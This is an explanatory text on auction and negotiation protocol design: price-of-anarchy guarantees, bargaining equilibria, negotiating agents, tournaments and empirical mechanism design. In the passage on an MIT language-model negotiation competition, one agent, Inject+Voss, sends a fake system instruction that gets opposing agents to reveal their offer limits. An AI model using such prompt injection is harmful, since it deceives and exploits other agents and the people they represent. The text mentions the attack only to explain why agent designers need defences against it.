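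Brown and colleagues tried to produce this division with four protocols, using 160 students:

- In the direct protocol, both report their ideals at the same time. Honesty is dominant but not obviously so. The students reached the intended division in 49% of cases.
- In the obviously strategy-proof protocol, both start with 10 and can ask to move up or down. If they choose opposite directions, one unit moves from one to the other at each step until somebody stops. They reached the intended division in 44% of cases.
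- When one student reported first and the other then replied, the figure was 54%. The first student has no dominant strategy under this protocol.
- In a version of the direct protocol, both could see each other's provisional report and revise their own until time ran out. The figure was 74%.

The gap between the first two protocols is not statistically significant, but the theory predicted a clear advantage for the obvious one. The students did find its individual steps easier. They made the right choice at 68% of decisions, whereas only 35% of reports in the direct protocol were honest. But when the intended division was not 10 each, the students needed between two and seven steps to reach it, and a mistake at any step could stop them. Mistakes mattered less in the direct protocol, because a dishonest report often leads to the same division as an honest one. There, 71% of reports were best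 replies to what the other student had actually reported.

These students knew each other's ideals, which made a good reply easier to guess than if the ideals had been private. The 74% figure comes from only 24 students, so it is less certain than the figure for the direct protocol, which comes from 52. The experiment nevertheless shows that counting honest reports is a poor way to evaluate a protocol, because an evaluator also needs to know how much harm the mistakes do.

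### Guarantees for the worst case

The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed another approach, which measures a system by its worst equilibrium and does not require honest behaviour. For an auction, the price of anarchy is the smallest share of the possible total gain that bidders and seller together realise in any equilibrium, in any environment of the kind considered. Some papers use the inverse, so 1.58 means the same as 63%.

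This measure does not require choosing between equilibria, or even finding them. Finding the equilibria of a first-price auction is hard when bidders differ, and the survey *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) calls trying to do so a futile way to bound their inefficiency. A much shorter argument shows that every equilibrium of a first-price auction for one item achieves at least half the possible gain.

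Let *V* be the highest value and *p* the winning bid. Suppose the bidder with value *V* bid *V*/2 instead. If that bid won, the bidder would gain *V*/2. If it lost, the bidder would gain nothing, but *p* must be at least *V*/2, so in either case the gain is at least *V*/2 − *p*. In equilibrium the bidder already does at least this well on average, and no other bidder makes an average loss, since each could bid zero. Adding the seller's revenue, *p*, to the bidders' gains gives an average total of at least *V*/2.

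A better alternative bid improves the guarantee. Let the bidder draw a bid *b* at random between 0 and (1 − 1/e)*V*, with density 1/(*V* − *b*), where e is about 2.718. A winning bid of *b* gains *V* − *b*, which cancels the density, so the average gain is at least (1 − 1/e)*V* − *p*. The rest of the argument is the same, and the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Private information doesn't affect this guarantee, because the alternative bid depends only on the bidder's own value and never causes a loss.

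The argument uses equilibrium only to show that a bidder does at least as well as it would with the alternative bid. The lower limit on what that alternative would earn holds whatever the others bid. Tim Roughgarden called games with this kind of limit smooth and showed that the resulting guarantees extend well beyond equilibrium.

In particular, they extend to no-regret learning. An agent that plays the same game many times can work out what each single action would have earned on average if it had used that action in every round. Its regret is the best of these averages minus the average it actually earned. It is a no-regret learner if its regret falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. For example, if an item is always worth 80 cents to a bidder in a first-price auction, and the bidder bids 60, 40 and 40 cents in three rounds while its rival bids 10, 30 and 50, it gains 20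 cents, then 40, then nothing. A constant bid of 31 cents would have gained 49 cents in each of the first two rounds, so the bidder's regret is (98 − 60)/3, or about 13 cents per round. Many simple learning programs bring regret down to zero by making bids more likely if they would have done well in the past.

In the long run, a no-regret bidder earns at least as much as the best fixed bid would have earned. It therefore earns at least as much as it would have with the random alternative bid, whose expected earnings are an average over fixed bids. The 63% guarantee still holds when we repeat the addition using averages over all rounds. The bidders need not know how their rivals' values are distributed or reach an equilibrium. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends such guarantees to smooth games in which agents have private information.

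The guarantee covers only average efficiency over the long run, not efficiency during the weeks that the advertisers took to adjust their bids to a new auction rule. It also doesn't cover how the gains are divided, and a seller may be able to exploit bidders that learn in a predictable way.

### Known limits for first-price auctions

More specific assumptions give a higher guarantee. *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proves that, with one item and independent private values, every Bayesian equilibrium realises at least 86.5% of the possible gain. Some environments come arbitrarily close to this bound, so it cannot be improved. Earlier work had shown only that the best possible bound lay between 74.3% and 86.9%. The proof relies on the structure of equilibria, so the smoothness argument does not extend the result to learners.

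Losses occur when bidders differ. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) gives an example in which one bidder's value is always 1 and the other's varies. The bidder with value 1 bids below 1 and sometimes loses to a rival with a lower value, and the two realise about 94% of the possible gain. Steering bidders towards a better equilibrium doesn't always help. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) shows that the 86.5% limit is the same for the best equilibrium in each environment as for the worst.

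Sellers may also offer several items at once, each in its own first-price auction. According to *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026), Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos established the 63% guarantee for such auctions. The guarantee requires bidders' values to meet a condition that, among other things, prevents items from being worth more together than separately. The 2013 paper shows that no higher guarantee is possible.

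### What weaker assumptions cost

Second-price auctions do badly when judged by their worst equilibrium. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, as before, and one always bids 1 while the other always bids 0. The first bidder gets the item free, and the second could win only by paying at least as much as the item is worth to it, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The seller earns nothing, and the item often goes to the bidder who values it less. The table shows what a designer can conclude about the efficiency of the two auctions in this environment.

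| Behavioural assumption | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders use a dominant strategy if they have one | 100% | No prediction, as none exists |
| Bidders play the usual equilibrium | 100% | 100% |
| Bidders play some equilibrium | 75% in the case above | At least 86.5%, from the general limit |
| Bidders have no regret in the long run | 75% in the case above | At least 63%, from the general limit |
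| Bidders may do anything, but the item is sold | At least 50% | At least 50% |

A designer who trusts bidders to see their dominant strategy can be sure only of the second-price auction, while one who fears the worst equilibrium has reason to prefer the first-price auction. The laboratory evidence fully supports neither position. Bidders often miss the dominant strategy, by about a dollar in Kagel and Levin's auctions and by enough in Li's to put the price off by $5 to $8 on average. But few bids in Kagel and Levin's auctions were below the bidder's value, and the worst equilibrium requires a bidder who always bids zero.

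The general limits are valid but loose. In this environment, giving the item to the wrong bidder every time would still realise half the possible gain, so a guarantee of 63% rules out little. A designer also cannot rank two protocols by their guarantees alone. One protocol may have the lower guarantee only because of an environment that will never occur, and do better in the environment the designer faces.

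Stricter standards for the agents' strategies also leave fewer protocols to choose from. Li shows that, when the only question is who gets an item or a contract, every obviously strategy-proof protocol is essentially a version of an ascending or descending auction. When people each own a house and want to trade, a well-known strategy-proof procedure finds a good set of swaps, but with three or more owners no protocol can produce the same swaps in obviously dominant strategies. When several substitute items are for sale and bidders' values are independent, obviously strategy-proof protocols can secure at least half the possible gain. Li regards obvious strategy-proofness as too demanding a standard when the agents are expert strategists and a trusted outsider audits the protocol.

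## How should an agent be designed once the protocol is fixed?

How much an agent needs to reason depends on the protocol. In a second-price auction, a program that bids what the item is worth to its client does as well as any other, but in bargaining, a program that reasons better can earn its client more. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) distinguish protocols that prescribe the agents' behaviour from protocols that leave room for strategic reasoning and reward better reasoning more. A bidder in a Dutch or first-price sealed-bid auction has to predict its rivals' bids, so neither auction belongs in the prescriptive group, although the paper counts both among its four prescriptive auctions.

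Most research on negotiating programs concerns the alternating-offers protocol, in which one agent proposes a deal and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, notes that researchers have written hundreds of strategies for this protocol and its variants, with almost no guarantees of how well they perform. In a simple version of the protocol, however, a designer can work out the best strategy exactly.

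### Alternating offers without a deadline

Suppose a buyer and a seller can divide a gain of 1 as soon as they agree. They take turns proposing a division, for as many rounds as they like. A share received one round later is worth *δ* times as much, where the discount factor *δ* is between 0 and 1. Both agents have the same *δ*, and both know it.

Kraus (2001) explains in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* that equilibrium alone is too weak a requirement here because it allows empty threats. Suppose the seller's agent threatens to refuse anything less than the whole gain. If the buyer's agent believes the threat, it expects to get nothing whatever it does, so giving in is a best reply and the two strategies form an equilibrium. But if *δ* is 0.9 and the buyer offers 95%, the seller should accept, because even the whole gain would be worth only 90% a round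 later. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium from every point in the negotiation onwards, including points the agents never reach.

Let *x* be the proposer's share in an equilibrium of this kind. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *x* then, which is worth *δx* now. It therefore accepts *δx* and refuses anything less. The proposer offers exactly *δx* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *δx*, which gives

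*x* = 1/(1 + *δ*).

Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that there is no other subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let *M* be the most and *m* the least that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder never accepts less than *δm*, so *M* ≤ 1 − *δm*. A responder always accepts more than *δM*, so *m* ≥ 1 − *δM*. Combining these gives *M* ≤ 1 − *δ* + *δ*²*M*, so *M* is at most 1/(1 + *δ*). The same steps with *M* and *m* exchanged show that *m* is at least 1/(1 + *δ*), so both equal 1/(1 + *δ*).

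If *δ* is 0.9, the first proposer gets 10/19, or about 53%, and the other agent accepts immediately. An agent's whole program is to propose keeping 10/19 and to accept any offer of 9/19 or more. As *δ* approaches 1, the split approaches 50/50.

This program is right only for this game. If the seller proposes first with a discount factor of 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8, the seller gets (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 71%, by the same reasoning. An agent therefore needs to know how patient its opponent is, and has reason to hide its own client's impatience. With more than two agents, there may be no unique answer. Kraus describes data centres that bargain over which of them will store new data. If they know each other's preferences, any allocation that every centre prefers to breaking off the talks can be the outcome of stable strategies. To choose among these allocations, each centre proposes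 one, and they adopt the proposal that scores highest on an agreed measure, such as the sum of their utilities.

### How a deadline changes the best strategy

Suppose that both agents get nothing unless they agree within a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, the proposer can take everything because the responder gets nothing by refusing. One round earlier, the responder will accept only if it gets at least *δ*, the present value to it of taking the whole gain in the next round. If *x*ₖ is the proposer's share with *k* rounds left, then *x*₁ = 1 and *x*ₖ = 1 − *δx*ₖ₋₁.

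| Rounds left | Proposer's share if *δ* = 0.9 | Proposer's share if *δ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 34% | 5% |
| 11 | 69% | 95% |
| 50 | 52% | 20% |
| 51 | 53% | 80% |
| No deadline | 53% | 50% |

When the number of rounds left is odd, the current proposer will also make the last offer, so it gets a larger share. The less value is lost by waiting, the more the last offer matters. With *δ* at 0.99, an agent that proposed an equal split would give away 45% of the gain if eleven rounds were left, while the other agent would refuse the same proposal if ten were left.

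In Binmore and Vulkan's example, the seller waits for the buyer's deadline and then demands almost the buyer's full value. This is an extreme case, because the seller loses nothing by waiting. The strategy also depends on the seller knowing both the deadline and the buyer's value. If it knows the deadline but thinks the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, its best final demand is 50, which the buyer refuses half the time. A buyer's agent should therefore hide both its deadline and its value. The seller must also be sure of making the last offer, which is hard to guarantee on a network that delays messages.

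A protocol can create the same opportunity by ending every negotiation at a fixed time. The system that Binmore and Vulkan worked on did this, but they recommended a random ending instead. Suppose each refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks end and both sides get nothing. Even an agent that doesn't mind delay should then value a share in the next round at only 90% of the same share now. Rubinstein's calculation applies with *δ* = 0.9, and neither side has the advantage of making the last offer.

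Agents often waste time in practice. Mohammad cites evaluations of alternating offers in which agents repeated an earlier offer more than 75% of the time, and explains that an agent that uses up the available time is likely to get more concessions.

### The ADEPT agents and their rules of thumb

British Telecom developed its system, ADEPT, with computer scientists at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London. One use was preparing a quotation for a customer who wanted a network. Up to six departments took part, and an agent replaced each of them. The agents negotiated the price of a service, its quality, and a completion date with penalties for lateness. One module in each agent decided when to open or reopen a negotiation, and another conducted it.

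The agents followed rules of thumb taken from human negotiation instead of calculating equilibria. Jennings and colleagues, three of whom worked with Binmore and Vulkan on ADEPT, defend this approach on the grounds that people struggle to express their preferences as numbers, the strategies that are best in theory usually take too long to compute, and a small change in the rules can invalidate a theoretical result. The agents they describe use simple formulas for making concessions. An agent can also look for a contract that is worth the same to its client but closer to the opponent's last offer, and it can add or drop issues when the talks are stuck. Jennings and colleagues acknowledge that such agents often reach inferior deals and that their makers need extensive simulations to find out how they behave.

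Binmore and Vulkan objected that ADEPT's agents adapted to little about their situation except how many agents were offering or requesting the same service. They also objected that the agents followed rules a newcomer could exploit.

In an invented example, two agents have ten rounds to divide a gain of 100, and both get nothing if they fail. Each starts by demanding 100 and lowers its demand by 10 per round, to a minimum of 10. They agree as soon as their demands total 100 or less. Two such agents agree in round six and get 50 each. An agent that demands 90 in every round does better against one of them, getting 90 because its opponent comes down to 10 in round ten. British Telecom could keep such an agent out of an internal system, but in an open market some firm would build one. If every firm did, these agents would meet each other and get nothing.

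### Should clients tell their agents the truth?

Binmore and Vulkan instead propose an agent that works out the best strategy for its client. They apply the revelation principle to the relationship between agent and client. The agent's maker can promise that the program will handle all strategy, so the client only has to report its preferences and information truthfully. If the client would benefit from appearing tough, the agent will do the pretending on its behalf.

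In the linear equilibrium of the double auction, for instance, a buyer's agent with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62. If the client, hoping for a lower price, says the item is worth only 0.6, the agent bids about 0.48, because it understates a figure the client has already understated. The agent pays less when it trades, but it trades less often, and the client's average gain falls from 0.151 to 0.131.

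Clients may not believe the promise. Binmore and Vulkan report an experiment by Guttman and Maes at MIT in which people used agents to trade in an electronic marketplace. The users consistently lied to agents they had designed themselves, because they thought appearing tougher would get them more. ADEPT had similar problems. Binmore and Vulkan argue that lying to a properly designed agent in this way is always a mistake.

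The users may still have been right about the agents they had. An agent that follows a rule of thumb converts the reported minimum into offers without checking whether they are the best available, so a client can sometimes do better by reporting a different minimum. In the earlier example of agents that lower their demands in equal steps, a client who would accept 10 can report a minimum of 55. Its agent then lowers its demand by only 5 per round, and in round eight it asks for 65 while its opponent asks for 30. The client gets at least 65 instead of 50. If both clients tell this lie, neither demand falls below 55 and they never agree.

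Even an honest client can give an agent the wrong information. Binmore and Vulkan distinguish what a client ultimately wants from what the client prefers as a means to that end. A client who asks for delivery on Monday may only need the goods by Thursday, when a trade fair opens. An agent that knew this could accept a later date in return for a lower price. The agent therefore has to ask what the client ultimately wants, which the client may never have thought through. In 2001, Jennings and colleagues found virtually no research on how people could instruct an agent to negotiate for them.

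### Clients of learning agents

Many advertisers bid through programs that learn from repeated auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask what clients should report to agents that are no-regret learners, and find that clients often gain by lying to their own agents.

In one example, two firms sell the same product through learning agents. With the numbers rescaled, each unit costs 60 to make, and the market price is 120 minus the total quantity. Each agent sets its firm's output using the cost that the firm reports. In the long run, the agents' average play approaches the equilibrium of the game with the reported costs, even if the reports are false.

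| Reported costs | Output | Price | Actual profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
| Firm 1 reports 45, firm 2 reports 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| Both report 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more than would maximize its profit against the rival's current output. The rival's agent responds by cutting production, and firm 1 earns more as a result. Both firms can reason this way. When each reports a cost of 48, neither can gain by changing its report alone, but both earn less than if they had told the truth.

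In this type of market, honesty remains an equilibrium between the clients if at least one firm would produce nothing when both are truthful, or if production costs neither firm anything. Kolumbus and Nisan also study two-choice games in which the players' interests are opposed, such as a game where one player tries to match the other's coin and the other tries to avoid a match. In these games, honesty is stable only if the equilibrium stays the same when the players swap places. A client with a dominant strategy can still gain by misreporting to its learning agent if it would do better by publicly committing to a different strategy before the other player responds.

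Surprisingly, a client in a second-price auction can gain by overstating its value to its own learning agent. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated a repeated second-price auction between two agents with values of 1 and 0.5, both using a common no-regret learning method. The high-value agent soon won every time, at an average price of about 0.27. Once the other agent always lost, every bid between 0 and 0.5 earned it nothing, so it kept bidding across that range instead of settling on 0.5. If a client with a value of 0.4 faces this low-value agent and reports 0.4, its own agent always loses. If the client reports 1, its agent wins at about 0.27 and the client gains 0.13 per auction.

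In a first-price auction, a low bid by the losing agent doesn't reduce what the winner pays, but the winning agent can lose if it bids too low. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that for a large class of learning methods, if the bids settle into a stable pattern, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value. Clients are then effectively in a second-price auction, so it is best for them to report their true values to their agents, apart from a loss that vanishes over time. People who bid directly in a first-price auction, by contrast, can gain by bidding below their true values.

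These results don't contradict Binmore and Vulkan's claim, because it concerns a different kind of agent. They assume that the agent chooses the best complete strategy for its client, allowing for how each move affects what the others do later. Given a truthful report, such an agent could still behave as it would have after a lie, and would do so if that were profitable. In the example of the two firms, it would produce 30 units without being lied to, because it would foresee the rival's cut. No-regret learners compare their actions with the alternatives while taking the others' past play as given. They therefore ignore how the others would have reacted, and the client makes up for this by lying.

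The claim also requires that opponents respond only to the agent's moves. If they could read the client's report, a false report might change their behaviour directly, and even an agent with perfect foresight could not achieve the same effect by its moves alone.

### What a tournament score measures

Agent makers who cannot derive the best strategy often test their programs in tournaments. An agent's average score depends on the other agents entered, which make up the field. For example, ten agents might play the earlier ten-round negotiation over 100, each meeting every other agent once. If nine lower their demands steadily to 10 and one always demands 90, the stubborn agent averages 90 and the others about 46. If five of the steady agents are then replaced with agents that lower their demands in the same way but never below 40, the stubborn agent, whose program has not changed, fails to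 agree with any of those five. It averages 40 and finishes last, while the steady agents still average about 46 and the new ones about 44.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results* lists 24 agents, the best of which averaged 5,948 points and the runner-up 5,844. Each average covers only 24 negotiations, and these two agents' scores varied so much between negotiations that the standard error of each average is more than 800 points. The 104-point difference is therefore almost no evidence of which agent is better, even against these opponents.

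In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a much larger competition for language models. Participants wrote prompts for an agent and practised by bargaining over a used lamp. The final agents then negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin tournament. The first version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, reports 253 participants, and the published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, so the competition compared prompts. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* explains that the judges considered the value the two agents created together, the value each claimed for itself, the impression each made on its counterpart, and each agent's efficiency.

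The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and had safeguards to keep this analysis secret. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. Another agent, Inject+Voss, claimed the most value but was in the bottom 4% for satisfaction. A client who cared only about money and would never meet the same counterpart again might prefer Inject+Voss to NegoMate.

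Inject+Voss depended on a weakness in the agents it faced. It sent what looked like a system instruction telling the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. It then used the answer to bargain. The trick gains little against agents that recognise it. It was possible because the agents exchanged free text, which lets an agent try to give its opponent new instructions as well as make offers. Anyone designing an agent for such a protocol has to defend against messages that theories of offers and counteroffers don't cover.

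An agent whose prompt demanded ruthless tactics also did poorly. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it claimed little value because other agents routinely walked away from it. Across the competition, agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, while agents with more dominant prompts got more out of the deals they did reach. These are correlations. People wrote their own prompts and the researchers did not assign warmth at random, so other features of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to stay.

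An agent's results against programs may not carry over to people. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that the models fixed on extreme points of the range of possible agreements, while people adapted to the situation. An agent tuned to exploit one kind of opponent may do badly against the other. An agent maker should therefore test against the opponents it expects to meet, which requires forecasting what other makers will build.

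### Commitments and visible code

An agent can sometimes gain by letting opponents see more than its moves. Binmore and Vulkan mention an agent that commits itself to acting without information by visibly declining to gather it. Work by Vulkan and Sjaak Hurkens suggests that firms could use such commitments to deter competitors.

Visible code allows much stronger commitments. In Rubinstein's game, the threat to refuse anything less than the whole gain was empty because the agent would do better to accept 95%. But if the seller's agent runs a program that refuses anything below 95%, and the buyer can read the program and knows that nobody can change it, the threat is credible and the buyer's best reply is to take 5%. If both sides install such programs, they never agree.

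Programs can also make their actions depend on each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in a 2004 paper, *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the purchasing example with Ash and Birch, the only equilibrium was for both firms to bid 14, with average profits of 5 and 2, although both would have earned more by bidding 20. Suppose each firm now submits this program:

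- If the other program is identical to this one, bid 20.
- Otherwise, bid 14.

Both firms bid 20, so Ash earns 8 and Birch earns 5. If Ash submits anything else, Birch's program bids 14, and Ash can earn at most 5. If Birch submits anything else, it can earn at most 2. Neither firm gains by changing its program alone, so bidding 20 is now an equilibrium outcome. The buyer pays 20 instead of 14 under the same auction rules.

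Many other outcomes are also possible. The programs could have Birch always bid 20 while Ash tosses a coin to choose between 14 and 20. Ash would then earn 9 on average and Birch 2.5, which is still more than Birch could get by deviating. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any profits that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player earns at least what it could guarantee itself if the other tried to minimize its profit. The firms therefore have to agree on which pair of programs to use, and Ash would prefer the coin toss.

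The simple program is fragile, because a single different character in the other firm's code makes it bid 14. In 2014, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues proposed a remedy, which they applied to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, so two programs with different code can still cooperate. Each firm also has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. A client that publishes its agent's code has to keep its deadline and minimum price out of it.

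## How can a protocol be tested when its equilibria cannot be derived?

The auctions and bargaining games discussed so far have few moves, and most of their equilibria can be written in one line. Other protocols run for months, link several markets and give agents new information every day, and nobody can work out their equilibria by hand. A designer can still write a program that carries out the rules, have other programs play the agents, and record what each one earns.

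Simulation alone shows little about a protocol, because some set of agents can produce almost any outcome. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method that combines simulation with equilibrium analysis. The analyst simulates many combinations of strategies, then looks for those in which no agent could gain much by changing its own strategy.

### From simulations to a comparison of rules

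When the aim is to choose between protocols, researchers call the method empirical mechanism design. It has six steps:

1. Choose the rule settings to compare, such as several reserve prices.
2. Choose a limited set of strategies that agents might use.
3. Under each setting, simulate every combination of these strategies many times.
4. Average what each strategy earned in each combination. These averages are the payoffs of an empirical game.
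5. Find the equilibria of this game, or approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by switching.
6. Calculate revenue, efficiency or another criterion in those equilibria, and compare the settings.

Steps 2 to 5 supply the behavioural assumption *B*(*p*), and step 6 gives the value *V*(*p*, *B*).

The two sealed-bid auctions show how this works, because we already know the right answer. Two bidders have values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the analyst allows only two strategies, bidding half one's value and bidding all of it. With enough simulations, the average profits approach these figures:

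| Own bid | Rival's bid | Own profit, first-price | Own profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of value | Half of value | $16.7 | $25.0 |
| Full value | Half of value | $0 | $29.2 |
| Half of value | Full value | $8.3 | $12.5 |
| Full value | Full value | $0 | $16.7 |

Bidding half the value is better under the first-price rule whatever the rival does, and bidding the full value is better under the second-price rule. The seller earns $33.3 on average in both equilibria, so the procedure gives the correct result that the two auctions raise the same revenue.

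Wellman and colleagues give an example that is harder to solve by hand. Three bidders compete for three items, sold one after another in first-price auctions. Each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to its winnings. In 10,000 simulations of each combination of these strategies, a bidder earns 51.5 on average if all three bid 30%. It would earn 44.2 by switching to 50% and 28.9 by switching to 70%, so all three bidding 30% is an equilibrium. With five bidders, all bidding 30% is no longer an equilibrium, because each earns 37.6 but one that switches to 50% earns 39.2.

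### A rush to buy on the first day

The Trading Agent Competition for Supply Chain Management let researchers apply the method to rules that had not worked as intended. Norman Sadeh conceived the competition in 2002, and research teams entered programs that ran simulated computer factories. *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) describes a game in which six agents compete over 220 simulated days. They buy components from eight suppliers, assemble 16 models of computer, and bid against each other for customers' orders. An agent has 15 seconds to make each day's decisions, and stock left over at the end is worthless.

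In the first competition, in 2003, a supplier charged *b*(1 − *f*/2) for a component, where *b* was the component's base price and *f* was the share of the supplier's capacity up to the delivery date that was still free. On the first day nobody had ordered anything, so *f* was 1 and every component cost half its base price, the lowest price possible. Customers would pay between 75% and 125% of the components' total base price for a finished computer, so buying at half price looked safe.

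*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes what followed. In its first qualifying game, the University of Texas agent, TacTex, asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component on the first day. Other teams noticed, and by the second seeding round most agents were buying heavily at the start. This made sense for each agent, but together they committed to most of a year's supplies before they knew how many computers customers would want. When demand turned out to be low, they had to cut prices to sell the stock.

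The University of Michigan's agent, Deep Maize, was built to respond to demand as it changed, so the rush hurt it. Before the second semi-final, the Michigan team added an order designed to block the other agents. On the first day, Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, or 170 days' production, by day 30. The supplier offered either what it could deliver by day 30 or the whole order later, and reserved capacity for it. Agents whose requests the supplier handled afterwards could get very little. Deep Maize then accepted only the partial delivery, of at most 14,000 units, and refused the rest. The organisers had foreseen such orders and had made suppliers give lower priority to agents that refused offers, but the Michigan team thought blocking was still worthwhile.

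Deep Maize played in one of the two semi-final heats. Agents in that heat ordered an average of 27,377 units per component and supplier on the first day, and made an average profit of $7.02 million. Agents in the other heat ordered an average of 70,744 units and lost an average of $17.51 million. Different agents played in the two heats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Deep Maize's blocking order. Across all the semi-final and final games in the analysis, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million without it, but the difference was only marginally significant. Blocking helped most when customer demand was low, and appeared to reduce profits when demand was very high.

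Estelle and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with two versions of Deep Maize that differed only on the first day, when one bought heavily and the other acted as it would on any other day. They simulated each combination at least 30 times, with and without an agent that placed the blocking order, and adjusted the profits for differences in demand.

| | No blocking agent | One blocking agent |
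|---|---|---|
| Effect of each extra heavy buyer on total profit | −$20.9 million | Not significant |
| Chance of buying heavily when all agents use the same equilibrium strategy | 82% | 3% or 99% |
| Average profit in that equilibrium | −$9.59 million | $5.92 million or $7.01 million |
| Largest possible gain from switching strategy | $10.6 million | $0.97 million |

Without blocking, the agents were heading for an equilibrium in which they all lost money. Blocking made first-day buying almost irrelevant and was profitable enough to persist. When agents could choose among all three strategies, there were four equilibria in which each agent sticks to a single strategy, and each had between one and three blockers. One new strategy made the agents as a group more profitable without any change to the rules, so a bad outcome with one population of agents doesn't show that the protocol would produce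 it with every population.

### Why a higher storage charge would not have worked

The organisers considered the rush a flaw in the game and changed several rules for 2004 to discourage it, but the agents continued to buy heavily at the start. In *Empirical Mechanism Design*, Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) investigated whether a different storage cost, the daily charge on the components and computers an agent has in stock, would have helped. They used simulations to estimate how first-day buying varies with the charge, and concluded that no reasonable setting would have been likely to achieve the organisers' aim. Gatchel and Wellman (2025) report in *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* that the 2006 study analysed five storage costs, and that none deterred the early buying without sacrificing profitability.

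One possible explanation is that the charge applies to goods in the warehouse, not to orders. In 2003 an agent called Jackaroo placed large orders in the first week for delivery at regular intervals. An agent that does this gets the low early prices but never holds much stock, so a higher charge costs it little.

The 2005 rules changed the suppliers' behaviour more deeply. Suppliers hold back about half of their future capacity for later orders, and an agent that turns down too many offers pays higher prices and gets fewer parts. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) reports that these changes seem to have made first-day buying much less important. The storage-cost study appeared in 2006, after the new rules, and its result supports the decision to change the suppliers' behaviour instead of relying on the storage charge.

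### Strategies that the analyst left out

An empirical game contains only the strategies the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst of the sealed-bid auctions had tested bids of 70% and 100% of value instead of 50% and 100%. In the first-price auction, both bidders would choose 70% and the seller would earn $46.7. The second-price auction would still earn $33.3. The analyst would mistakenly recommend the first-price auction for its 40% higher revenue, and more simulations of the same bids wouldn't reveal that real bidders could bid lower and remove the difference.

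An equilibrium at the edge of the tested range may disappear when the range is widened. In the three-bidder example, bidding 30% was an equilibrium, but 30% was also the lowest bid allowed. Wellman and colleagues later add a strategy of bidding 40%, which earns 50.5 against two bidders who bid 30%. Bidding 30% against them earns 51.5, so it is still an equilibrium. It might not be if bidders could also bid 20%.

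A better approach is to use a program to search for the missing strategies. In the double oracle method, the analyst finds an equilibrium among the current strategies, searches for the strategy that would do best against it, adds that strategy to the game, and repeats. The search can stop when no new strategy does better.

A game in the survey shows why the order in which an analyst adds strategies matters. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 always earn 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2, 8 against strategy 3, and 4 against itself. Suppose the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order. With only strategy 1 in the game, an agent could gain 3 by switching to the missing strategy 4. With strategies 1 and 2, both agents play 2 in equilibrium, and the possible gain rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5. The analysis seems to be getting worse until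 the analyst adds strategy 4 and the gain falls to zero. Double oracle adds strategy 4 straight after strategy 1 and finds the equilibrium at once.

For complicated games, the search can use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind combined this with empirical games and called the method policy-space response oracles. They also proposed training against wider mixtures of opponents, because a strategy trained only against the current equilibrium can be too specialised. No version of the method is known to be best for every game.

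The same search can help when the available strategies suit only the old rules. Both versions of Deep Maize in the 2003 experiment, for example, came from a program that its makers had written for that year's game. Simulating such programs under new rules shows how the old agents would perform, but not what their makers would build next. Searching again under each candidate setting gives the agents a chance to adapt, but it takes a lot of computation because every setting needs its own simulations.

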